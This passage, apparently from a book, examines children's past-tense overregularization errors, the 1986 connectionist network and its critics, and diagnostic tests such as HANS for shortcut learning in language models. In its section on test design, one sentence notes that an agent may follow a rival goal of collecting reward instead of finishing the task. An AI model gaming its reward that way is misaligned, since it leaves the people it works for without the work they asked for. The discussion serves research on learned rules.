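Maratsos favours a competition account, on which a child who has learned both "goed" and "went" at first accepts either, and gradually drops the one she never hears. How long this takes depends on how often she hears the correct form. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she has to hear an irregular form 200 times before she stops making errors, and that her error rate falls steadily from 50 per cent to zero over that time, averaging 25 per cent. If she hears the form 100 times a week, the competition lasts two weeks, and her error rate for that verb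 over 150 weeks of recording would be 25 × 2/150, or about 0.3 per cent. If she hears it only twice a week, the competition lasts 100 weeks and the rate would be about 17 per cent. So both accounts roughly predict a low pooled rate. Most of the recordings also capture only 1 or 2 per cent of what a child says, so they could easily miss a two-week burst of errors.

In *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004) used much fuller recordings of one boy, whom they call Brian. They recorded him at home with his mother for 330 hours, from his second birthday until just before his fourth. For the first 14 months this captured an estimated 8 to 10 per cent of his speech, and after that they recorded at a similar density for one week a month. His overall error rate was 7.8 per cent, but it varied with how often he used each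 verb and over time, reaching 43.5 per cent in one set of recordings shortly before he turned three.

| Brian's uses of the past form | Number of verbs | Average uses by his mother | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 29 | 52 | 23.1% |
| 10–49 | 16 | 157 | 13.8% |
| 50–99 | 3 | 736 | 14.3% |
| 100 or more | 4 | 961 | 1.9% |

Among the verbs that Brian overregularized, how often his mother used the past form correlated at −0.62 with his error rate. He got "say" wrong once in 219 attempts and "throw" 9 times in 12. This supports the importance of frequency but doesn't favor either account, because hearing a form often should strengthen the memory of it on one account and help it win the competition on the other.

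Brian's errors on verbs he heard often are harder to explain by blocking. He made errors on about a quarter of his past-tense uses of "come" and kept making them for almost a year, although his mother said "came" 898 times in the recordings alone. Before his first recorded error with "go", she had said "went" 1,040 times in the recordings, which suggests that he had heard it from her more than 10,000 times. He had also used "went" correctly before he made 11 errors in less than two months and then stopped. It is hard to believe that his memory of "went" was still too weak to block a rule after so many hearings. However, the number of errors is small, and the worst set of recordings had only four past-tense uses of "go", three of them wrong.

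Brian's noun errors pose a different problem for the view that children make these errors only when memory fails. If that view is right, the proportion of regular words in the language shouldn't matter. Consistent with this, Marcus reports that individual children's error rates for plurals such as "mans" don't differ significantly from their rates for past tenses. Brian's overall rates were also fairly close, at 5.6 per cent for nouns and 7.8 per cent for verbs, but his noun errors began three months earlier than his verb errors and were at first more frequent. Maslen and colleagues think this is because the ratio of regular to irregular words is much higher for nouns than for verbs. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on one child and only 28 noun errors.

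### The case for blocking

Marcus and colleagues had expected the objection that a low average could hide a short period of frequent errors. A child who made no errors for 28 months and then got 96 per cent of her irregular verbs wrong for one month would have an average error rate of 3.3 per cent. They looked for such months and found none. Sarah's error rate was 12 per cent in her worst month, and even Abe, whose overall rate of 23 per cent was by far the highest, reached only 50 per cent in his.

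They also looked at verbs separately, counting only those a child had used at least ten times. Adam got none of his 32 verbs wrong more than 10 per cent of the time. Sarah got "throw" wrong seven times out of ten, but none of her other 25 verbs more than 30 per cent of the time. They left out rarer verbs because a verb that a child uses once can only have an error rate of 0 or 100 per cent. Maratsos answers that an average over 22 such verbs is much more reliable than the rate for any one of them. That seems right, and leaving out the rarer verbs removes those on which both accounts predict the most errors.

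A better defence is that the child may not yet have learned the irregular form of a rare verb. A girl who has never noticed "threw" has nothing to block "throwed", so her errors with that verb aren't evidence against blocking. To test this, Maratsos counted only uses after a child's first recorded correct form, and error rates for rare verbs were still high. Abe said "ate" in his first month of recordings and kept making errors with "eat" for months.

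Defenders can also point out that children seem to know which form is right. Marcus and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which Stan Kuczaj, Abe's father, asked children aged three to nine to judge sentences spoken by puppets. In 14 of 15 comparisons, the children favoured the correct irregular forms over the overregularized ones. Children who overregularize have also objected when their parents imitated the errors. This is good evidence that children aren't indifferent between the two forms, but it doesn't show that the irregular form blocks a rule, since children could also favour it because it is the stronger of two competing forms.

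Abe is the hardest case for the idea that errors come from poor retrieval. He was a fluent talker who did well on a vocabulary test, and once he began marking the past tense, he did so more consistently than Adam or Sarah. Maratsos also points out that Adam and Sarah used many irregular past forms before they used many regular ones, while Abe learned both kinds together. His "add -ed" pattern may therefore have been strong while his irregular forms were still new.

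Some errors add the regular ending to the irregular past form. Ten of Brian's 11 errors with "drive" were "droved". To say this, he must have retrieved "drove", which should have blocked the rule. Marcus and colleagues suggest that in such cases a child retrieves the word without the information that it is a past form, and so treats it like any other verb. This is possible, but it adds a second kind of memory failure to the theory, and that failure would have to happen to Brian repeatedly with the same verb.

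Supporters of blocking could reply that children must hear an irregular form hundreds or even thousands of times before they use it reliably. Maratsos accepts that this would fit the data but argues that blocking would then make the same predictions as competition. If so, the low overall error rate no longer favours blocking. This wouldn't count against rules in general, because a stored word could compete with the output of a rule as well as with a pattern in a network. Maratsos therefore concludes that the errors support neither side of the dispute between rules and networks.

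### "Ringed" and "ricked"

Berko's test with invented words such as "wug" also included verbs. When she showed children a man who knows how to "rick" and told them that he did the same thing yesterday, 73 per cent said that he "ricked". Only 17 per cent gave "rang" as the past of "ring", and none of the preschoolers did. Children said "ringed" instead. Berko misread the card to one boy and told him that the bell rang. When asked what the bell did, he said "It ringed." She corrected him, and he replied that he had said that, then repeated "It ringed."

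A child who says "ricked" or "ringed" is adding -ed to a verb that she has probably never heard with that ending, although only "ringed" is an error. "Ricked" is slightly better evidence that she can do this, because the tester invented the verb and she can't have memorised its past tense. "Ringed" is more informative about how the regular pattern interacts with memory, because "ring", unlike an invented verb, has an irregular past tense that the child either hasn't learned or didn't use.

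The form of an answer shows which pattern the speaker used, and scoring answers only as correct or incorrect can hide this. For the invented verb "bing", half of the adults said "bang" or "bung", following verbs such as "ring" and "cling", but only one child out of 86 said "bang". Berko accepted both "binged" and "bang", so a child and an adult could both be marked correct after extending different patterns.

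Invented words are also useful with children who make few errors. In the 1990 study, six of the 25 children with individual transcripts never overregularized a verb in their recordings. Each of the six produced between 52 and 130 irregular past forms, so an error rate of 2.5 per cent would mean only one to three errors per child. A researcher who relied on errors couldn't tell whether these children had learned the regular pattern. Berko's test used invented words, so it didn't depend on such errors, and the whole test took ten to fifteen minutes.

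But this kind of test is a poor guide to how often children make errors in everyday speech. When Kuczaj asked children to complete sentences with real irregular verbs, the overregularization rate was 29 per cent at ages three to four and 49 per cent at ages five to six. Marcus and colleagues suspect that hearing the tester say "swing" makes it easier to answer "swinged". They checked this in sessions where Abe had used both the correct and the overregularized past of the same verb. An adult had said the verb's plain form beforehand in 10.4 per cent of the cases where he made an error and 4.4 per cent of those where he didn't. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it fits their explanation.

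"Ringed" and "ricked" are good evidence that children go beyond the forms they have memorised. However, a child could produce either by applying a rule that covers every verb or by extending a pattern from similar words such as "kicked" and "picked". Marcus, who argues that children use a rule, accepts that overregularization alone doesn't prove this, because in 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a neural network that made such errors without any explicit rule.

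## Can a network without written rules make the same errors?

Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, chose the past tense because other researchers often cited errors like "goed" as evidence that children learn rules. They agreed that rules describe much of what people say, but compared language to a honeycomb, which gets its regular shape from balls of wax pressing against each other. A rule can describe that shape without being written anywhere in the wax. They wanted to show that children's errors could arise in the same way.

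### How the network forms a past tense

The network takes the sounds of a verb's plain form, such as "come", and produces the sounds of a past tense. It has 460 input units and 460 output units, each either on or off. Every input unit connects to every output unit, for a total of 460 × 460 = 211,600 weighted connections.

Each unit stands for a sequence of three sound features, not for a word or the ending -ed. To encode "came", the program cuts it into overlapping triples: the start of the word, k and the vowel; then k, the vowel and m; then the vowel, m and the end of the word. Each triple turns on 16 units. One of the units for the middle triple stands for "a consonant that blocks the mouth, then a vowel, then another such consonant", so it also turns on for "tap" and "keep". Words that sound alike therefore share many units, and what the network learns about one affects the others.

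Each output unit i adds up the weights of its connections from the input units that are on:

net_i = Σ_j a_j w_ij

Here a_j is 1 if input unit j is on and 0 if it is off, and w_ij is the weight of the connection from j to i. The probability that the output unit comes on is

P(i on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net_i − θ_i)/T))

where θ_i is the unit's threshold and T sets how random the network is. If T is 15 and the sum exceeds the threshold by 45, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or about 0.95. If the sum falls short by 45, the probability is about 0.05.

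All the weights start at zero. In training, if an output unit is off when the correct past tense requires it to be on, the program adds 1 to the weight of every connection to it from an active input unit, and lowers its threshold by 1. If the unit is on when it should be off, the program does the reverse. If the unit is right, nothing changes.

### Why the network overregularizes

Rumelhart and McClelland explained the errors using a much smaller network that had eight input units and eight output units. Each input turns on one unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two and swap 7 with 8, so that 2 4 7 becomes 2 4 8. There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible inputs, and one of them, 1 4 7, is an exception that stays unchanged.

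They first trained this network on just the exception and one regular example, 20 times each. It learned to get each output unit right nearly 90 per cent of the time, since two examples aren't enough to show which one is the exception. Then they trained it on all 18. After ten rounds it treated the exception, 1 4 7, as regular and tended to answer 1 4 8. Nine of the 18 inputs include unit 7. Eight of those require the network to turn on output unit 8, and only the exception requires it to leave that unit off, so the training mostly strengthens the connection from 7 to 8.

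The network relearns the exception because its weights change only after a mistake. Once it gets the regular inputs right, they have little further effect on the weights, but the exception keeps changing them. Connections from units 1 and 4 gradually become strong enough to overcome the swap when both units are on. After 40 rounds the network still got the last part of the exception wrong more than half the time, but after 500 it was nearly always right.

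The full network went through the same stages. Rumelhart and McClelland trained it for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it for another 190 rounds. Its performance on the common irregular verbs dropped as soon as training on the new verbs began. For about 20 rounds, regularized forms such as "comed" were stronger than the correct ones, and then the correct forms recovered. By the end, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

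Preschoolers often leave a verb unchanged if it already ends in t or d, as "hit" does, and the network tended to do this too. Nobody had designed it to, so this resemblance is better evidence for the model than the rise and fall of "comed", which its makers had set out to reproduce.

### Errors that children don't make

Two years later, Pinker and Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* with an argument that also relied on errors. They thought models were too easily praised for making mistakes, and gave the example of a "model" of a car engine that does nothing, and so reproduces the engine's failure to start on cold mornings. They argued that a good model should also get right what people get right, and should not make mistakes that people never make.

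Rumelhart and McClelland tested the trained network on 72 regular verbs that it had never seen. For 48 of them (67 per cent), the correct past tense was its only strong response. For another 12, the correct form was one of two or more strong responses, so they could fairly say that it was among the candidates for 60 of the 72. But a speaker who hesitated between "kid" and "kidded" as the past tense of "kid" would not seem to know the rule well.

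The kinds of errors the network made are more informative than their number. For six verbs, including "jump" and "warm", it had no strong response. A rule that adds -ed to any verb would produce "jumped". The network has nothing that stands for "any verb", only connections between particular features of sounds, and Pinker and Prince argued that it fails when a new verb shares too few of those features with the verbs it has learned. For other verbs, its strong responses included "membled" for "mailed", "toureder" for "toured" and "typeded" for "typed". It also applied irregular patterns to regular verbs, giving "sept" for "sipped" and "slept" for "slipped".

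Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that children aren't perfect either, since those in Berko's study gave the regular past tense of her invented verbs only 51 per cent of the time. But this compares how often children and the network fail, not which errors they make, and Rumelhart and McClelland themselves thought people were unlikely to produce the network's "membled" or "toureder".

These odd forms turned up only because, in this one test, the network could produce any string of sounds. The procedure was so slow that using it throughout training would have taken over three years of computer time. In most of their other tests, Rumelhart and McClelland supplied a few candidates for each irregular verb, such as "came", "come", "comed" and "camed", and measured how well each one fitted the network's output. Such a test can show which of the listed errors is most likely, but it can't reveal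 an error that isn't on the list.

### Two ways to say "ated"

Children sometimes say "ated" as well as "eated", and "ated" tends to come later. In the network, forms like "ated" also grew stronger relative to forms like "eated" as training went on. The network can produce these blends of irregular and regular forms because it can change a vowel and add an ending at the same time. The resemblance to children was fairly weak, since the average strength of the blends never rose above 0.15, and Rumelhart and McClelland counted a response as likely only if its strength reached 0.2.

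Pinker and Prince proposed a different cause for errors like "ated" in children. A child may mistake "ate" for the plain form of the verb and add -ed to it as usual. Marcus and colleagues later explained Brian's "droved" similarly.

Because both explanations predict "ated", Pinker and Prince looked for errors that only one predicts. A child who thinks "went" is a plain form should sometimes say "wenting", and Abe often did. Other children said "Can you broke those" and "She gonna fell out". A child who blends patterns should sometimes combine -ed with a wrong vowel, as the network did when it gave "sepped" for "sip". In the transcripts of four children, Pinker and Prince found 13 cases of an irregular past form with an extra ending, such as "tooked", but only one possible blend with a wrong vowel, "brekked".

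In an experiment by Kuczaj, children turned sentences about what someone "will" do into sentences about what the person "already" did, so they heard the plain form of the verb, such as "eat", just before answering. Errors like "ated" almost disappeared. Hearing "eat" should not have prevented these errors if the children were blending "ate" with "eated". The children and the network could both produce "ated", but apparently for different reasons.

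### A dip that came from the training examples

Pinker and Prince also showed that the network's U-shaped curve depended on a change in its training data. For the first ten rounds, the network trained on ten verbs, two of them regular (20 per cent). From the eleventh round, it trained on 420 verbs, 336 of them regular (80 per cent), and its performance began to fall at exactly that point.

Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that their schedule exaggerated the change, but defended it by saying that a child first learns the most common verbs, which are mostly irregular, and that her vocabulary then grows very quickly. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of children's speech. About half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, and the proportion did not rise before the errors began. Plurals are an even clearer case, because only four of the 25 most common nouns for countable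 objects have irregular plurals, so a child never goes through a period when most of the nouns she knows are irregular. Yet a child named Adam said "feet" nine times in his recordings before he first said "foots".

This is probably their most damaging criticism, because the U-shaped curve was the main evidence that the network learned as children do. The curve had the right shape, but it came from a change that children don't experience.

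### Rules can produce the same dip

Pinker and Prince then sketched a simple program that uses explicit rules and makes the same errors. The program guesses a rule from each verb it meets. "Speak" and "spoke" suggest a rule that changes the vowel between p and k, while "walk" and "walked" suggest a rule that adds a t sound. Each new example of a rule adds 1 to its strength. When two rules compete, the program multiplies each rule's strength by how closely the verb fits it.

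Suppose "speak" fits the vowel rule with a score of 0.75 and the regular rule with a score of 0.2. After one example of the vowel rule and two of the regular rule, "spoke" scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and "speaked" scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the program produces "spoke". After two more regular verbs, "speaked" scores 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and the program switches from the correct form to an overregularized one, as a child does.

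Pinker and Prince offered this to show that the network's success came from two features unrelated to the absence of rules: patterns get stronger with each example, and they compete with each other. They did not mean it as a serious theory of how children learn. They made a similar point about which types of irregular verb children overregularize most. Early in its second stage, the network's ranking of these types correlated with the children's at 0.77, but this fell to 0.31 and then 0.14 as training continued. Simply counting how many irregular verbs share each vowel change gave a correlation of 0.71 with the children's ranking.

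### One system or two?

McClelland returned to the dispute in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, written with Karalyn Patterson. By then his opponents held that irregular forms come from memory and the rest from a rule. McClelland and Patterson argued that a single network produces both.

Their first argument is that irregular verbs aren't very irregular. The past tense "kept" keeps the k and p of "keep" and adds a t sound, as the regular pattern would, so only the vowel is unusual. By their count, 177 of 181 irregular verbs follow the regular pattern in part, and the only exceptions are "be", "go" and verbs built on "go". A single network can use the same connections for "kept" and "peeped", but a memory separate from the rule can't use what the two verbs share. This makes a single system seem more efficient, though it is not strong evidence that children have one. Pinker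 and Prince had already suggested that irregular verbs resemble each other partly because of the history of English, and partly because people forget the ones that don't fit a pattern.

Invented verbs provide a stronger argument. Albright and Hayes found that people rated a regular past tense more highly when the invented verb resembled a large group of verbs that are all regular. For example, more than 300 English verbs end in sounds like those of "rush" and "laugh", and all of them are regular. If the regular rule applied equally to every verb, this resemblance shouldn't affect the ratings. Meaning also affected people's answers in a study by Ramscar. They tended to give "frank" as the past of the invented verb "frink" when the context suggested drinking, and "frinked" when it suggested blinking or winking.

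McClelland and Patterson also re-examined errors made by people with brain damage. Some patients do worse on regular past tenses than on irregular ones. These systematic errors seem to have come from a difficulty with sounds, although they look like evidence of a damaged rule and an intact memory. One group of ten patients scored 20 per cent on regular verbs and 37 per cent on irregular ones. Regular past tenses are often harder to pronounce because they end in more consonants. When the researchers used lists matched for this, the patients scored 29 per cent on regular verbs and 26 per cent on irregular ones.

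These findings count against the version of the rule theory in which a rule applies to all verbs alike, but not against every theory with rules. McClelland and Patterson accept that if rules could vary in strength, develop gradually and depend on sound and meaning, a model built from them might become "empirically indistinguishable" from a network. That would be another case of Quine's problem, since no error would be evidence for one over the other.

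### A modern network without the odd errors

Many linguists took Pinker and Prince to have refuted neural networks in general. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, tested this view on a more recent design. One part of their network reads the verb one sound at a time, and another produces the past tense in the same way, looking back at the input as it goes. It doesn't need the triples of features that the 1986 network relied on. They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and held out a fifth of the total for testing.

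The network learned nearly all of its training verbs, including the irregular ones, and got 98.9 per cent of the regular verbs in the final test set right. Kirov and Cotterell compare this with 67 per cent for the 1986 network, but that figure covers only the 72 new regular verbs. They found no blends like "ated". When the new network got a new irregular verb wrong, it always overregularized, as in "throwed". They say the 1986 network often treated regular verbs as irregular, and illustrate this with "ping" becoming "pang". The new network rarely made such errors, but it did produce "thun" for "thinned" and "traud" for "tried".

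The network's "throwed" is less like a child's error than it looks. A child who says "throwed" has usually heard "threw" many times, but the network had never been trained on "threw". "Throw" was in effect an invented verb, so "throwed" is more like "ricked" than like "ringed".

The network's errors during training are a better comparison, because it had already seen the correct forms of the verbs it got wrong. Kirov and Cotterell kept the mix of verbs constant and found no overall U-shaped curve, but the network did go back and forth on individual verbs. For "fly", it gave "flied" early on, then "flew", then "flied" again, then "flay", and it settled on "flew" only after about 70 rounds. Children also alternate between correct and overregularized forms, as Abe did with "came" and "comed", but "flay" is not an overregularization.

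Kirov and Cotterell also tested a program by Albright and Hayes that learns written rules. It got every new regular verb right but never preferred an irregular form, even for irregular verbs in its training data. So on new irregular verbs, it made the same kind of error as the network, but more often.

### Equally accurate networks that disagree

Kirov and Cotterell also reported that their network's answers for invented verbs matched people's answers better than the rule program's did. They trained only one network for this comparison. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained 20 networks with the same design, using two slightly different sets of verbs and different random starting weights. All 20 learned the real verbs almost perfectly.

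The researchers then gave the networks invented verbs such as "scride", for which people might say "scrided", "scrode" or "scrid". They ranked the verbs by how often people gave the regular form, ranked them again by the probability a network assigned to that form, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Across the 20 networks, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular forms. Kirov and Cotterell's figures, 0.48 and 0.45, were at the high end, which suggests that their network was not typical.

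Some of this variation could come from how it was measured. The networks usually gave more than 98 per cent of the probability to a single form, so tiny differences could change the ranking. Corkery and colleagues therefore checked how often a network's top five forms included all the plausible forms of a verb, and found that this rate also varied between networks. The networks nearly always agreed on the most likely form but rarely on the second most likely.

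Corkery and colleagues tested the idea that networks differ as people do, and that each should stand for a single speaker, by pooling the answers of 50 networks. The pooled answers' correlation with people's was 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. For four of the invented verbs, about 7 per cent, the pooled answers favoured an irregular form where people nearly always chose the regular one. The older rule program matched people best on six of eight measures.

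Training the networks for less time brought them closer to people on invented verbs. After ten rounds the correlations were 0.47 and 0.50, but the networks knew only 6.5 per cent of the real irregular verbs, while English-speaking adults know nearly all of them. These networks therefore resembled adults on invented verbs and on real irregular verbs only at different stages of training.

The networks' correct answers on real verbs had hidden all of these differences.

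### A dip with nothing to do with language

English verbs differ in sound, meaning and frequency all at once, which makes it hard to say why a network gets one wrong. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, avoids this difficulty with a task in which both the rule and the exception are simple formulas. The network receives a number x between 0 and 1 and has to produce

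f(x) = sin(2πx) + 0.8, if x is between 0.55 and 0.70

f(x) = sin(2πx), otherwise

The sine curve is the rule, and the raised section is the exception. About 15 per cent of the training examples come from the raised section at every stage of training, so the criticism of the 1986 training schedule does not apply here.

To see which formula the network is following, Sabatelli subtracts the rule's answer from the network's answer and averages the result over the middle of the exception:

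Δ = average of [network's output − sin(2πx)], for x between 0.58 and 0.67

Δ is 0 if the network follows the rule there and 0.8 if it has learned the exception. Averaged over 20 training runs, Δ reached about 0.65 early on, fell to 0.43 and then rose towards 0.8. Meanwhile, the network kept improving on the regular inputs. At x = 0.6, the rule gives −0.59 and the exception gives 0.21. If Δ at that point matched the average, the network's output would have fallen from 0.06 to −0.16 and then risen towards 0.21.

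The rarer the exceptions, the larger the dip. When they made up 2.5 per cent of the training examples, Δ fell by about 0.5, and when they made up 40 per cent, it hardly fell at all. Sabatelli also tried three other curves as the rule, with the same exception added to each. Two of them gave a dip, and with one of these Δ fell from 0.768 to 0.412. The third was

4(x − 0.5)³ + 0.5 sin(4πx)

and with this rule the fall was only 0.005. Sabatelli concludes that the form of the rule matters as well as the rarity of the exceptions, and leaves open which properties of the rule are responsible.

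Some of the early success may have been an accident. The average of sin(2πx) between 0.58 and 0.67 is about −0.70, so a network that always answered 0 would have a Δ of about 0.70 and would seem to have learned most of the exception. As it learned the sine curve, its answers there would move down towards the rule, and Δ would fall. For the rule that gave no dip, the average over the same range is about +0.48. A network that answered 0 would start with a Δ of about −0.48, on the opposite side of the rule from the exception, so it would have no early success to lose.

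This can't be the full explanation, because Sabatelli reports that the error on the exceptions fell by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 before it rose. But it might account for much of the difference between the rules. Putting the exception below the curve would test this. If the dip depends on where an untrained network's answers happen to lie, it should disappear for the sine curve, and if it depends on competition between the rule and an exception the network has already learned, it should remain.

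A child says either "came" or "comed", but a network's answer could fall between the rule and the exception. The average Δ of 0.43 in Sabatelli's task could reflect such answers, or it could mean that the network followed the rule in some training runs and the exception in others.

### Rules and analogy in language models

Regular patterns are poor test cases for the dispute, because a learner that applies a rule and one that copies similar words will usually produce the same forms. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, therefore looked at how the language model GPT-J turns invented adjectives into nouns. English adjectives in -able normally take -ity, as in "availability", and those in -ish take -ness, as in "selfishness". Adjectives in -ous and -ive are less predictable, since English has both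 "curiosity" and "seriousness".

The researchers fitted two simple models to the words in GPT-J's training text, one that learns rules and one that works by analogy, comparing a new word with stored words. Both predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for the regular endings, but the analogy model did much better for the variable ones. GPT-J's choices also depended on how frequent individual words were, even with regular endings, which is easier to explain by analogy. These results are good evidence against the particular rule model they tested, although a richer set of rules might have done better.

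Networks can also extend an irregular pattern further than people do. Some Spanish verbs use an irregular stem for "I" in the present tense and for every person in the present subjunctive. For example, "pongo" ("I put") and "ponga" have the irregular stem, but "pones" ("you put") does not. *Evaluating the cognitive reality of Spanish irregular morphomic patterns* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2025) compared Spanish speakers with transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. When given invented verbs, the speakers tended not to follow the irregular pattern, while the networks preferred it. How strongly the networks preferred it depended on how many irregular verbs they had trained on.

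### Why a mismatch tells more than a match

A network with no written rules, a program made only of rules, and a child can all turn "speak" into "speaked". Most English verbs take -ed, so almost any learner that picks up common patterns will sometimes apply this one too widely. A matching error may therefore reveal more about English than about the mechanism that learned it. If the error is equally likely under two theories, observing it doesn't favour either.

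A shared error is stronger evidence when few mechanisms could produce it. If children regularly said "sepped" for "sipped", that would favour the 1986 network, because it combines vowel changes and endings in a way that produces such forms, which most rule-based theories don't predict. But transcripts of children's speech contain almost no errors of this kind.

A mismatch is usually more informative, because a model that often makes an error people never make must differ from them somewhere, though it can be hard to tell where. "Membled" might have come from how the 1986 network learned, how it coded sounds, or the separate procedure that turned its output back into words. Rumelhart and McClelland thought a few extra connections among the output units might have removed the strangest forms. Kirov and Cotterell changed the whole design, and the blends disappeared even though the new network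 had no written rules either. Pinker and Prince were right to count "membled" and "toureder" against the 1986 network, but those errors were much weaker evidence against networks in general.

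## How are tests built so that a wrong answer identifies the rule?

In a diagnostic test, the designers work out in advance which wrong answer a particular rule would give. The 1986 network's error "membled", by contrast, was found by accident.

Test designers start by stating the intended rule and a rival rule that fits the training examples about as well. For an agent, the rival may be a goal, such as collecting reward instead of finishing the task. Next they build diagnostic items, on which the two rules give different answers, and write down the wrong answer that the rival rule would produce. They also need control items, which look much like the diagnostic items but get the same answer from both rules. A learner that follows the rival should pass the controls and fail the diagnostic items in the predicted way. If it fails both, the items may be too hard or unfamiliar. A teacher uses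 the same method when setting 63 − 29 to find out whether a child borrows, and 58 − 23 to check that the child can subtract at all.

### The word-overlap shortcut

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) applied this method to natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. The intended rule depends on what the sentences mean. The rival rule is to answer yes whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. A learned rule like this is a shortcut, because it uses a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general.

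The shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made only from its words fits the training data well. McCoy and colleagues searched MNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, for pairs whose second sentence used only words from the first. The shortcut gave the right answer for 2,158 of them and the wrong answer for 261. About half of the 261 had a negation only in the first sentence, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could keep the shortcut and add an exception for words like "not".

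A control item pairs "The judge was paid by the actor" with "The actor paid the judge". The first sentence implies the second, so the right answer is yes, and the shortcut also gives yes. The matching diagnostic item pairs "The actor was paid by the judge" with "The actor paid the judge". Here the right answer is no, but the shortcut still gives yes. Both items use the same words, so a difference in vocabulary can't explain why a model passes one and fails the other.

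The full test, HANS, has 30,000 pairs built from 30 templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs. Some pairs test narrower versions of the shortcut, such as accepting any unbroken run of words from the first sentence. A model that followed that version would conclude from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced. To make it harder for a model to get the right answer in other ways, HANS leaves out pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", where a model could reject the second sentence as absurd without looking at the first.

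Of the four models tested, all trained on MNLI, the best was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It got 84 per cent of MNLI's own test pairs right. On the HANS pairs for the word-overlap shortcut, it got 95 per cent right where the shortcut gives the right answer and 16 per cent where it gives the wrong one. When the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", BERT scored 0 per cent.

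A model that guessed would have scored about 50 per cent. A score of 16 per cent is much better evidence for the shortcut than a score near 50 would have been, because confusion alone doesn't make a model answer yes more often. Online workers also found HANS fairly hard, averaging 76 per cent, but they did about equally well whether the right answer was yes (75 per cent) or no (77 per cent), so they probably weren't using the shortcut.

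HANS has no pairs in which the second sentence adds a new word, so a model that answered yes to any short sentences about doctors and lawyers would get the same scores as one that answered yes because the words overlap. BERT's result on MNLI shows that it didn't answer yes to everything, but MNLI uses a different kind of sentence. Control pairs such as "The judge paid the actor" and "The judge paid the doctor" would help to tell the two explanations apart.

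McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models with 30,000 extra pairs in the style of HANS, and BERT's errors on the test almost disappeared. So BERT could learn the task, but MNLI had too few examples that required it. In another experiment, they included passive sentences whose answer was no in the extra training, but left out those whose answer was yes. BERT then scored 0 per cent on the kind they had left out, which it had previously got right. It had apparently learned to answer no after any passive sentence, a new shortcut that produced the opposite error.

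### One run or every run?

Those scores came from training each model once. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. All the runs used the same pretrained BERT and the same training pairs, and differed only in the order of the pairs and in the random starting weights of the small final part that chooses the answer.

| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
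|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| HANS, passive ("The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The 100 runs performed almost identically on MNLI, and every run gave the right answer on the same 66 per cent of the pairs. On the swapped sentences, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. A researcher who tested only one of the worst runs might have concluded that BERT trained on MNLI can't tell subjects from objects, while one who tested one of the best would have reported modest success. The error on swapped sentences is therefore specific to particular runs. All 100 runs made the error on passive sentences, so that error is evidence about the combination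 of this pretrained model and this training set.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the runs fall into two groups, one that uses sentence structure and one that uses the words regardless of their order. It also cites a finding that the two groups occupy separate low-error regions in the space of possible weights. If so, small random differences at the start of training can determine which of two quite different rules a network learns.

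Both studies are out of date as evidence of what language models can do, because the leading models of 2026 have little trouble with sentences this simple.

### Errors that form early and stay

The answer can also depend on when in training someone runs the test. Manna, Snyder and Tabor saved copies of their small language model between its 100th and 30,800th weight updates. In nine categories of grammar, the model favoured the ungrammatical sentences early on and the grammatical ones later, and no category showed the reverse change. The model kept favouring the ungrammatical sentences in 24 categories, and favoured the grammatical ones both early and late in the other 34.

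A test of the early copies would have found wrong preferences in 33 categories, and nine of those would have gone away with more training. The other 24 are better candidates for a learned rule. Manna and colleagues think the model's main preferences form by about the 6,000th update, and that the model may then reinforce a wrong preference instead of correcting it. They plan to look for ways to change training at that point to prevent this.

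However, the researchers classify the categories by comparing average perplexities, which one very odd sentence can distort. Perplexity rises as the model gives a sentence's words lower probabilities. Suppose three grammatical sentences have perplexities of 50, 50 and 900, and their ungrammatical partners have 60, 60 and 300. The model favours the grammatical sentence in two pairs out of three, but the averages are 333 and 140, so the category would count as an error. The researchers admit that many of the test sentences are odd. It is safer to count the pairs in which the model favours the grammatical sentence, which they also do.

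The study follows a single model, so another run might get stuck on other categories. But the categories that were hard for this model also tended to be hard for people and four other language models. Its accuracy across all the categories correlated with theirs at 0.38 to 0.52.

The researchers also proposed their rival rule, about common word pairs, after seeing many of the errors. Under that rule, a model may choose questions that begin "What could" over grammatical ones that begin with "What" and a noun because "What could" is a more common pair. A stronger test would use new sentences, including some where the rival rule predicts the error and some where it doesn't.

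### Rule or resemblance?

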